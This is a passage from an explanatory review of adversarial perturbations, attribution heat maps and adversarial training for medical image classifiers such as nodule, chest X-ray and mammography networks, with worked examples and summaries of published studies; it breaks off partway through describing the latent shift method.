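Pixel 2 is black and contributes nothing to the score, but the perturbation changes pixel 2 as much as pixel 1, which contributes 2 of the 2.25. This mismatch arises because a pixel's contribution depends on its weight and brightness, while the perturbation depends only on the weight. Attribution error can't explain it, since the contributions are exact and add up to the score.

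On a radiograph, pixel 2 might represent a patch of dark lung beside a nodule. Its darkness adds nothing to the score, but brightening it would lower the score because the round spot might then be part of a blood vessel. An adversarial search can therefore change the score by adding evidence that is absent from the film as well as by altering evidence that is there.

The contributions also depend on what the image is compared with. Multiplying weight by brightness compares each pixel with black. If the comparison is with mid-grey (0.5) instead, the contributions are 1, 1 and −0.25, so pixel 2 counts as much as pixel 1. If each pixel were a superpixel, LIME would give the black-based contributions when it covered the pixels in black and the grey-based ones when it covered them in mid-grey. The overlap between a LIME map and a perturbation can therefore change with the fill colour even if the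 network and the film stay the same.

A plain gradient map would give the pixels values of 2, 2 and 1, in exact proportion to the perturbation. It would pass the overlap test for every linear classifier, including one that had learned to rely on a hospital's marker. So the test mainly measures whether a map shows sensitivity to small changes.

Even a map of sensitivity could fail this test, because most of a square lies outside any highlighted region. Suppose a map highlights 10% of the pixels, and each of these affects the score twice as strongly as a pixel elsewhere. The smallest change that reverses the classification is then twice as large at each highlighted pixel. But only 31% of the total squared change falls inside the region, because nine times as many pixels lie outside it.

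Where a perturbation falls also depends on how the search measures its size. In the three-pixel example, suppose squared changes to pixels 2 and 3 count four times as much as squared changes to pixel 1. The smallest change that reverses the classification is then about (−0.86, 0.21, −0.11), which falls mostly on pixel 1, even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) limits the perturbation by a perceptual loss, which is meant to approximate how different two images look. On everyday photographs, the resulting perturbations tend to highlight objects. A scattered perturbation may therefore reflect the choice of distance measure as well as what the network learned.

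### What the mismatch does show

In the JSRT example, small changes elsewhere in the square reversed the classifier's answer even though the highlighted edge of the nodule looked the same. This disproves a doctor's common assumption that the answer will stand as long as the highlighted edge doesn't change, and it shows that the heat map doesn't list everything the answer depends on. The edge may still have contributed a lot to the original score.

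A fairer test compares the attribution maps from before and after the perturbation. In the three-pixel example, the contributions after the perturbation are 1, −1 and 0. They have changed by −1, −1 and −0.25, which adds up to −2.25, the whole drop in the score. The difference between the two maps therefore accounts exactly for the reversal, although the first map alone did not indicate it.

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022) describes a test of explanation methods for sound and image classifiers. The researchers altered an input to change the classifier's answer, then checked whether the methods identified the altered regions as influential. They knew which change had produced the new answer, so they knew what a correct explanation should identify.

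The observation rests on little evidence, since Woods and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with one square from one film and report no measure of overlap. Uncorrelated maps and perturbations would still overlap somewhat, because a map that covers 15% of a square would contain about 15% of an evenly scattered perturbation by chance. A proper measurement would calculate the share of the squared change inside each map and divide it by the map's share of the area, for all 154 nodules. Ratios clustered around 1 would support the claim that the maps and the perturbations are unrelated.

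The resolution of Grad-CAM's grid probably doesn't explain the mismatch. If this ResNet-44 halves its 32 × 32 grid twice, as the standard design does, the last layer has 8 × 8 cells, each about 5.6 mm wide. Cells that small are enough to separate most nodules from their surroundings.

The preprint also objects that an invisible change to the input invalidates the whole explanation. But if the change also reverses the network's answer, a faithful explanation should change too. The instability may then come from the network, and a better heat map would not remove it.

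### Penalising the gradient during training

The next step was to make the network itself more stable. If the output changes steeply with the pixels, a tiny perturbation can reverse it, so Woods and colleagues added a penalty on the gradient to the usual classification loss:

penalty = ( ψ / (K · N) ) · Σ_k Σ_j | ∂y_k / ∂x_j |²

Here x_j is one of the N input values, y_k is one of the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. A network with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, and computing all their gradients for every image would take too long, so the researchers drew K outputs at random each time. In their tests, K = 1 worked as well as K = 8.

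Shrinking the gradient alone would not help. If the weights in the three-pixel example were halved, the penalty would fall to a quarter, but the score would also halve, and the smallest reversing change would still have an L2 norm of 0.75. For a linear classifier, that distance is

distance = score / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

The classification loss falls as the score rises, so the two terms together push the network towards a high score with small weights, which increases the distance.

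The three-pixel image also illustrates why the perturbations might become easier to read. The smallest weights that give it a score of 2.25 are about 2.12, 0 and 0.53. The sum of their squares is 4.8 instead of 9, and the distance grows from 0.75 to 1.03. The smallest reversing change is now (−1, 0, −0.25). It turns both bright pixels black and leaves pixel 2 unchanged, so it alters only the pixels that contribute to the score.

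A real network uses the same weights to classify thousands of images. If pixel 2 is often bright on films without a nodule, its weight will stay negative, and a perturbation will still brighten it. In that case the change reflects real evidence, though it may seem odd to a reader who expects changes only inside the nodule.

The 2018 thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* had already used gradient penalties to build expert knowledge into networks and, in a simpler form, to defend against adversarial examples. Woods and colleagues combined their penalty with adversarial training and a smoother activation function, since the slope of the usual one jumps at zero. They also adjusted ψ automatically during training to reach a chosen classification loss.

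### From an attack to an explanation

To explain an answer, the researchers pushed the image towards or away from a chosen class by a fixed amount:

maximise (or minimise) s(x + δ), with the root-mean-square size of δ at most ρ

Here s is the network's probability for the class. The search follows the gradient until the change exceeds ρ, shrinks the change, and continues. The user then subtracts the original image from the result to see what was added or removed. Woods and colleagues call this an adversarial explanation. They fixed the size of the change because the smallest change that reversed the network's decision was often too small to reveal anything.

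For everyday photographs, ρ ranged from 0.075 to 0.15, or about 19 to 38 grey levels. These changes are many times larger than an invisible perturbation and can turn the object into something else. The results are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the correct answer may change too.

One of their photographs, of a cat, shows how such an explanation works. The network classified it correctly. When the researchers pushed the image further towards "cat", the body became darker and the face nearly disappeared, so the face had apparently counted against "cat". They suggest that the face was too small for the network to recognise. When they pushed the same photograph towards "truck", a truck appeared, and the network gave "truck" a probability of 0.57. After a change of the same size towards "cat", it gave "cat" a probability of 0.31. Grad-CAM produced nearly the same map for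 both classes.

The preprint shows the same technique applied to a lung nodule. In one image the search changed the network's output from "nodule" to "no nodule", and in another it emphasised the nodule. The change needed to alter the output was concentrated, unlike the scattered noise from the ordinary network. It was also much larger than that noise, though it moved the output less. One would expect both differences from a more stable network.

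The researchers call their technique "preliminary" in the caption to the image with the altered answer, which seems right. They report no accuracy for the penalised nodule network and no measure of how much of the change fell on the nodule. They also do not show a heat map from this network beside its perturbation, so readers cannot tell whether the original mismatch between the two had disappeared.

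Woods, Chen and Teuscher wrote in a 2019 symposium abstract, *Reliable Explanations via Adversarial Examples on Robust Networks*, that their explanations of medical images were significantly more sensible to a human operator than earlier ones. Neither the abstract nor the preprint describes a study with radiologists. For one everyday photograph, the researchers themselves picked the most convincing explanation in each of ten classes, and seven of their picks came from the network they favoured. They say a study with human operators would be worthwhile.

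One annotator looked at altered versions of 150 JSRT training images and marked 46 as still belonging to their original class. The researchers added these 46 to the training set and retrained the network. Its accuracy-robustness area rose from 0.00057 to 0.00095, while adding 46 altered images regardless of the annotator's verdict gave 0.00049. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 48 test films. The credits name only two of the researchers as annotators, and both worked in electrical engineering. A radiologist should judge whether an altered shadow is still a nodule. Even with everyday photographs, two annotators agreed on only 68% of the 106 images that both had judged.

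### The cost in accuracy

Woods and colleagues measured the drawbacks of their training methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher values in the last column mean greater resistance to attack.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy-robustness area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| Penalty, ψ = 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 |
| Penalty, ψ = 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 |
| Penalty, ψ = 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 |
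| Penalty, ψ = 12,000 | 56.5% | 0.0110 |
| Adversarial training only | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Network used for explanations | 68.4% | 0.0197 |

A weak penalty tripled the resistance without reducing accuracy, but readable explanations required a much stronger one. At ψ = 220, many perturbations still looked like random noise. They did not look like deliberate changes to the objects until ψ reached 12,000. At that strength, the smoother activation function raised accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0%, recovering much of the loss.

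The network that produced the explanations of the photographs combined all these methods, and its accuracy was 24 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. A similar network without adversarial training reached 68.7%, so adversarial training was not the main reason for the loss. The loss for nodules is hard to predict, because that task has two classes and far fewer images. But an explanation from the penalised network describes that network, so a hospital that kept the more accurate one for diagnosis could not assume that it uses the same evidence.

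In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) describe the same conflict in eye disease. They note that robust networks have more interpretable gradients but typically lose significant accuracy, and they call this loss unacceptable for clinical practice.

### Later explanations built from perturbations

Other researchers have since treated perturbations as explanations. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama, 2021) works with general images and derives an explanation from how an attack behaves on the input. *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (Yang, Bennett and Duncan, 2023) instead uses Grad-CAM to examine how adversarial training affects the explainability of chest X-ray networks. Conclusions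 from its Grad-CAM maps depend on the method being faithful to both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks.

The most detailed comparison for chest films is a master's thesis from Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Shiiba (2026), in *Explainability of Chest X-ray Image Classification Models Using Adversarial Examples*, ran seven attacks on two networks, a modified VGG16 and a vision transformer. Four of the five classification tasks were to distinguish a condition from no finding; the conditions were bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia, enlarged heart, and pneumoconiosis (lung scarring from inhaled dust). The fifth was to distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia. VGG16 classified 73% of test films correctly on the fifth task and 91% to 96% on the others. The transformer's accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across the five tasks. The pneumoconiosis test set had only 35 films.

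Several attacks produced nothing useful for explanation:

- FAB, which searches for the nearest class boundary, did not change a single answer of VGG16. DeepFool changed every answer of the same network, so this was a failed search and not a sign of stability.
- The one-pixel attack had little effect.
- The universal perturbation reduced VGG16's accuracy to 0% for one class and left it at 100% for the other. Shiiba suspects the order of the images, because nearly all those of one class came first when the program built the pattern.
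- Carlini-Wagner, and PGD on the transformer, often changed the answer, but the alterations were plainly visible.

For the remaining attacks, which were FGSM and DeepFool on both networks and PGD on VGG16, Shiiba took the absolute change at each pixel, smoothed it slightly and marked the strongest 15%. The marked areas tended to follow the outline of the body and the edges of bones and organs rather than cover the disease. The thesis concludes that the networks may have learned contrast across the whole image rather than the features of the lesions.

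This conclusion is doubtful for FGSM because the maps rank pixels by how much they changed, and FGSM by definition changes every pixel by the same amount. The ranking should therefore be nearly tied. The remaining differences may come from clipping, which keeps black pixels from getting darker and white pixels from getting lighter, or from how the program combined the three identical colour channels. On the pneumoconiosis images, everything outside the lungs had been blacked out, and the FGSM maps marked the whole lung on both networks. Clipping alone could produce that pattern, whatever the networks had learned. With PGD, the size of a change depends largely on whether the gradient kept the same sign over the five steps, and only indirectly on how steep it was.

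DeepFool's changes follow the size of the gradient more closely, so its maps deserve more weight. On VGG16, the maps varied with the task. For pneumonia, the strongest changes fell inside the lungs and on the neck and jaw. For telling the two kinds of pneumonia apart, they fell on the ribs and spine, and for pneumoconiosis, in the centre and at the edges of the lungs. The neck, jaw and spine are suspicious places for evidence of pneumonia, and a developer could cover them and test the network again. On the transformer, the strongest changes sat at the centres of the network's input patches on every task, a regular pattern that comes from the network's design rather than from anatomy.

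Shiiba acknowledges that each attack may need its own mapping method and measure. The three-pixel example raises a more basic difficulty. A strong change at the edge of the heart shows that the score is sensitive there, but it does not show that the edge produced the original diagnosis.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) draws a different conclusion from a similar map. It shows perturbations of chest films with a budget of 0.021, amplified tenfold to make them visible, and describes them as structured noise concentrated in anatomically informative regions. It infers that this noise disrupts the texture the network uses to recognise COVID-19. An amplified map can't establish that, because the same pattern might affect the score through edges or overall contrast. The edges of ribs and lungs are also anatomically informative, so this description and Shiiba's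 could fit the same picture. To decide between them, a researcher would have to outline the disease on each film, alter only the pixels inside the outline, then alter an equal number outside it within the same budget, and compare how much the score changes.

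## Predictive patterns people cannot see, and what training against them changes

An adversarial perturbation usually looks like noise, even when amplified. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it often exploits faint patterns that really do predict the class, rather than a quirk of one network. On this account, networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and the perturbation works by reversing them. People cannot see the patterns, so the picture looks unchanged to them. If the same is true of medical images, part of a classifier's accuracy comes from evidence that no radiologist can check.

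### How a pattern can be both predictive and fragile

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label *y* be +1 for a film with a nodule and −1 for a film without one. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change δ within the budget:

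average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a film has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, and each varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. On films with a nodule, half the pixels are on average 0.1 of a grey level brighter than usual and the other half 0.1 darker, always in the same arrangement. On films without a nodule, the differences are reversed. Nobody could see this. But a classifier can add up all the differences, counting the second half with the opposite sign:

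average total = ±0.1 × 65,536 ≈ ±6,554

standard deviation = 10 × √65,536 = 2,560

The sign of the total is correct on 99.5% of films, and after scaling, ρ is 0.93. A perturbation of 0.2 of a grey level per pixel reverses the whole pattern and lowers the average of y · f(x) to −0.93. A nodule that is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings would still be at least 19.6 levels brighter after a perturbation of that size. Neighbouring pixels in a real radiograph vary together, so a real pattern of this kind would be less reliable.

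### The relabelling experiment

To test whether such patterns exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random. A picture of a cat might get "dog".
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "dog".
4. Save the altered picture with the label "dog", although it still looks like a cat.
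5. Train a new network from scratch on these altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

The visible content of the new training images doesn't predict their labels, because the classes were drawn at random. Only what the perturbations added predicts the label "dog". If that were just a quirk of the first classifier, the new network would learn nothing that helps it recognise real dogs.

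The researchers also ran a stricter version that gave every image of one class the same new label, such as "dog" for every cat. A network that learned from the visible content would then call real cats "dogs", which would lower its accuracy. The table gives accuracy on untouched test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
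| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. One objection is that the perturbations might contain traces of visible features, such as a faint outline of a dog. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the result with fixed labels, because there the visible features point to the wrong class.

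This account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar nonrobust features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one will often mislead the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from those images were also misled most often by the first classifier's adversarial examples.

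### Are the patterns real?

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that mislead one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that nonrobust features are one cause of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate directions for, so the features interfere with one another.

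The experiment has held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published comments on it in the journal *Distill*, and even the initial sceptics replicated and extended the results. Researchers still disagree about whether the patterns are artefacts or real properties of the things in the pictures.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reasoned that a real feature should be useful no matter how a network learns. They built one set of images with only robust features and another with only nonrobust ones. They trained networks on each set, both with labels and with self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same picture or by removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had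 learned. The table gives accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as a share of what the same method achieved with natural images.

| Images contain | Training with labels | Matching altered copies | Removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features only | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Nonrobust features only | 65% | 7% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that nonrobust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The gap is large, but learning to remove noise does little to preserve a pattern as faint as the one in the nodule example, even if the pattern predicts the class almost perfectly. The results therefore show that the usefulness of such features depends on the training method, but they don't show that the features are unreal.

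### The experiment on medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels on five collections from MedMNIST, a public set of small medical images. The collections cover tissue slides, chest radiographs with and without pneumonia, retinal scans, CT slices of organs, and breast ultrasound. The images were 32 × 32 pixels. They trained every network from random weights, because pre-training would have brought in features from other images, and computed the perturbations with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255.

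The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a common class cannot dominate the result. Networks trained only on relabelled images scored 81.6% on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing among nine classes gives 11%. They also scored well above chance on the other three collections. A budget of 8/255 changed the figures somewhat but not the overall result.

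The pneumonia figure is close to the 83.7% scored by a network trained to rely mainly on robust features, so patterns that people can't see were almost as informative as visible ones. But Mouton and colleagues did not run the stricter version of the experiment with fixed labels, so leaked visible features may have contributed to the result.

Image size also limits what these patterns can be. If a chest film 35 cm wide is reduced to 32 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.1 cm. The patterns are therefore slight differences in brightness across centimetres of the chest, not fine texture in the lung. At this resolution even a 3 cm nodule is less than three pixels wide, so the results are weak evidence about nodules.

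### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training discourages a network from using nonrobust features. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of average [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For each small batch of images, the program runs PGD on every image with the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. It must run the attack again for each batch because every adjustment changes which perturbation is worst. Mouton and colleagues found that training with ten PGD steps took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

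In the invented nodule example, an attack with a budget of 0.2 of a grey level can reverse the faint pattern on every film. Any weight on the pattern then increases the loss, so training pushes that weight towards zero. With a budget of 0.05, the attack can only halve the pattern. The pattern would still indicate the correct answer on about 90% of films under attack, so training would tend to keep some weight on it. The budget therefore determines which patterns a network can use.

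For a small budget, the worst loss is approximately

L(x) + ε · Σ_i | ∂L / ∂x_i |

so adversarial training penalises steep gradients, much as the penalty in the lung-nodule experiment does directly.

Mouton and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs before and after the perturbation to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. They tested the networks on unaltered images, on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise, changed contrast and JPEG compression, and on images perturbed by AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

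| Collection and training | Unaltered | Corrupted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points and raised accuracy on corrupted images in all but the pneumonia collection. In that collection, even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well on corrupted images. "Nonrobust" means only that a pattern can be reversed in the worst case, by a perturbation optimised to do so. The same pattern may survive blur or noise, which are not designed to reverse it.

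On the tissue slides, the adversarially trained network was less accurate on corrupted images than on images attacked with AutoAttack. The corruptions can change pixels by far more than the 4/255 limit used in training, and training within that limit doesn't guarantee robustness to larger changes.

Mouton and colleagues list several limits of their study. The corruptions were artificial, and images from an independent source would be a better test. They did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, though doing so might have narrowed the gap. They used only one convolutional design, small two-dimensional images and classification tasks. They advise developers to avoid nonrobust features where they expect the images to change and safety and interpretation matter most, and probably to keep them where the only aim is accuracy on images like those used in training.

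Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe simple problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. The loss can also be small in practice. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports that adversarial training lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.960 to 0.954 for classifying kidney cancer, and from 0.782 to 0.754 on a second task. The training budget was only 0.0015, so training ruled out fewer predictive patterns than it did for the networks of Mouton and colleagues.

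### CT, mammography and MRI

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), Joel, Umrao and colleagues applied the same training to images closer to clinical use. They trained one network on 2,600 lung nodules on CT and another on 1,696 lesions on mammograms, both to tell whether a lesion was malignant. A third network detected cancer on brain MRI. All three were pre-trained VGG16 networks. The table shows the effect of PGD with a budget of 0.004, which is about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest gain in accuracy on altered images from adversarial training, across all budgets and the three attacks tested.

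| Images | Unaltered | PGD, budget 0.004 | Largest gain from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 42.9 points |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.9% | 35.7 points |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% | 73.2 points |

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same attack only reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 71.9%. Adversarial training helped less as the perturbations grew.

A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, takes these figures as a sign that the networks rely heavily on fine statistical patterns that clinicians can't perceive, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish that. Accuracy would fall in the same way if a network's score changed steeply and the perturbations were of Nakkiran's kind, matching nothing in real images. The relabelling experiment can distinguish these cases, but Joel and colleagues did not run it.

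Joel and colleagues found that the attack could also help identify ordinary images that the network was more likely to misclassify. For each test image, they measured how small a perturbation would change the network's answer, then set aside the most sensitive 20%. Accuracy on the remaining images was higher than on the full test set, by 5.9 points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. These figures imply that the network was right on about 52% of the CT images set aside, 62% of the mammograms and 73% of the MRI images. Joel and colleagues suggest sending such images to a radiologist. The attack adds less if many of them have scores close to the classification threshold, because the score alone would identify those.

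### Separate normalisation for altered images

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by changing how networks handle ordinary and altered films. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the average from each filter's output, divide by the standard deviation, and then apply a scale and shift learned in training. If a filter's output averages 2 on ordinary films and 3 on altered ones, a layer that handles both together subtracts 2.5, which is wrong for each.

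Dual batch normalisation gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers, and they share all the other weights. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L(θ′, γ; x, y) + max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y)

Here θ′ stands for the shared weights, γ for the normalisation parameters used on ordinary images and γ′ for those used on altered ones.

The researchers trained networks on 191,027 chest radiographs from the public CheXpert collection, with a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. They also used much smaller sets of knee MRI slices and CT images of lung tumours. Standard adversarial training clearly reduced the area under the ROC curve on the small sets, with a smaller reduction on the radiographs. Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation did not differ significantly from non-adversarial training on any of the three sets.

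The evidence that performance did not fall on the radiographs is weaker than it seems, because the test set had only 202 films and the researchers required a p-value below 0.001 for significance. Pneumonia was again an exception, with lower and less stable results after adversarial training, perhaps because only 2.4% of the CheXpert films showed it. On 22,433 films from another institution, the dual network performed almost as well as the ordinary one, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. The kidney cancer study also tested dual batch normalisation and found it no better than ordinary adversarial training, with an area under the curve of 0.946 on unaltered images.

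Han and colleagues report that the loss changes much more steeply around an image when the network uses its parameters for ordinary images than when it uses those for altered ones. The accuracy comes from the first set of parameters, but much of the stability may come from the second, which makes it harder to get both together. A hospital doesn't know in advance whether a film has been altered, so it would have to choose one set for all films, and a test of stability should use that set.

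Six radiologists then rated the networks' heat maps, which were plain input gradients. For 100 images of each type, they scored how well the map would guide a reader to the disease, from 0 (no correlation) to 5 (clear and unambiguous).

| Training | Chest X-ray | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial, dual batch normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

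The improvement is large, but the scores are still modest. On this scale, 2 means a doubtful correlation of moderate degree and 3 means a definite but partial one. The baseline is also low, and a Grad-CAM map of the ordinary network might have scored higher.

Han and colleagues also trained networks on films with random noise added, to test whether any kind of altered image would have the same effect as adversarial training. Noise helped a little, but worst-case changes helped considerably more. One radiologist gave the networks' maps average scores of 1.14 after training with weak noise, 1.35 after strong noise, and 2.14 after adversarial training.

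The better ratings reflect a change in the network, whose sensitivity became more concentrated on the disease. They do not mean that the maps became more faithful. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on nonrobust features. Han and colleagues leave open whether the better maps would help doctors diagnose more accurately.

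### Blurred mammograms

The relabelling experiment shows that a network can learn from patterns people can't see, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them when it diagnoses a patient, or whether doctors use them too. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) addresses these questions by comparing how removing fine detail from mammograms affects radiologists and networks.

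They used a Gaussian low-pass filter, which splits an image into waves of different lengths and weakens the short ones. A wave with *D* cycles per millimetre keeps the fraction

exp( −D² / (2 D₀²) )

of its strength, where D₀ is the cut-off. At the cut-off itself, 61% remains. The researchers used unfiltered images and eight strengths of filter, with cut-off wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm on the breast. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the filter doesn't depend on the network, so people and networks can take the same test.

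Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, which included 62 breasts with cancer. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at a randomly chosen filter strength, because a second viewing would not have been independent of the first. A statistical model estimated their readings at the other strengths, with separate terms for the type of lesion, the case, the reader and the filter. Five trained copies of a network made predictions for every examination at every strength.

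The results depended on the type of lesion. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), filtering made both radiologists and networks worse, so the experiment can't show whether the two use different evidence. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant cases from the rest. When the researchers pooled the two types of lesion, this difference between people and networks was no longer visible.

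The networks may have done badly only because they had never seen blurred images. Makino and colleagues therefore trained new networks on filtered mammograms and tested them on equally filtered ones. For microcalcifications, the strongest filters still reduced performance, which suggests that the fine detail contains information the networks need. For soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated the classes about as well as networks trained and tested on unfiltered images, so the original networks had relied on fine detail they didn't need.

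To locate this detail, the researchers had seven radiologists mark up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the inside harmed them much less. The networks therefore relied mostly on detail in places the radiologists had not marked.

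There were only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so a small effect on the radiologists could have gone unnoticed. A second network design gave similar results, though, so the finding is less likely to be specific to one network.

Nonrobust features differ from fine detail. They can be coarse, like the patterns in the 32 × 32 images of Mouton and colleagues, and some fine detail, such as a bright speck of calcium, is easy to see. This difference may be one reason networks lost little performance without fine detail in soft tissue lesions, but lost up to 12 points when adversarial training discouraged nonrobust features.

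### Disease or artefact?

An invisible pattern may be a real sign of disease. A tumour could alter the surrounding tissue too slightly for anyone to see at any one spot, but consistently enough for a network to add up the differences. The pattern may instead come from how the image was made. If sicker patients are more often scanned on a particular machine, or if a hospital stores their files differently, the labels will correlate with traces of the machine or the software. The experiment with converted microscope slides showed that networks can detect such traces.

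The relabelling experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the untouched test images come from the same source as the training images. A trace of the scanner would predict the label in both sets, just as a sign of disease would. If the network trained on relabelled images were also accurate on another hospital's images, a trace of the first hospital's equipment would be a less likely explanation.

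The other results also fit both readings. Blur or compression could erase a faint sign of disease as easily as a trace of the scanner, so the poor accuracy of ordinary networks on corrupted images doesn't show that their evidence was spurious. The location of the detail in the mammograms is also inconclusive, because image regions away from a lesion may contain information about cancer that radiologists don't use, but they also contain traces of the machine and the image processing.

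Adversarial training doesn't distinguish signs of disease from irrelevant markers, because it selects patterns by how large a change is needed to reverse them. A bright hospital marker in the corner of a radiograph differs from its background by many grey levels, so a perturbation limit of 4/255 can't hide it and the network can go on using it. A faint but real sign of early cancer might fall within that limit, and the network would then learn to ignore it.

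## Realistic edited images as a test

An adversarial perturbation shows where a classifier's score is sensitive, but to a radiologist it usually looks like speckle. Woods and colleagues made these perturbations easier to interpret, but they had to train the classifier differently to do it. Other researchers leave the classifier as it is and restrict the changes by using a second network, called a generator, to produce the altered image. The generator is trained on real scans, so its output usually looks like a scan, and a radiologist can name what changed, such as a fainter opacity or a smaller heart.

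### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

A counterfactual image is a realistic edited version of an image that the classifier labels differently from the original. It shows what would have to be different in the original for the label to change, for example from "nodule" to "no nodule" on a chest radiograph.

An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged for the classifier's new answer to be an error, whereas a counterfactual image may change the correct answer, and the tester usually hopes it does. If a classifier depends on the nodule, an edit that lowers the classifier's score should make the nodule fainter. If the edit instead removes a hospital's marker and leaves the nodule as clear as before, the tester has probably found a shortcut.

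An adversarial example only has to stay close to the original in pixel values, so it can contain noise that no X-ray machine would produce. A counterfactual image can differ from the original by many grey levels, but it has to look like a real radiograph. Some researchers combine the two approaches by making realistic edits that are supposed to preserve the diagnosis.

| | Correct answer | Size of the change | Appearance |
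|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Stays the same | Within a small budget | The same film with faint noise |
| Realistic adversarial edit | Should stay the same | Can be large | A slightly different, plausible film |
| Counterfactual image | May change | Can be large | A slightly different, plausible film |

The last two rows differ only in what happens to the correct answer, and someone has to check that for each image.

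### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, presented a simple way to make counterfactual chest X-rays. It needs the classifier *f* and an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder *E* turns a film into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder *D* turns the code back into a film. Latent space is the set of all possible codes. The method has five steps:

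1. Encode the film: z = E(x).
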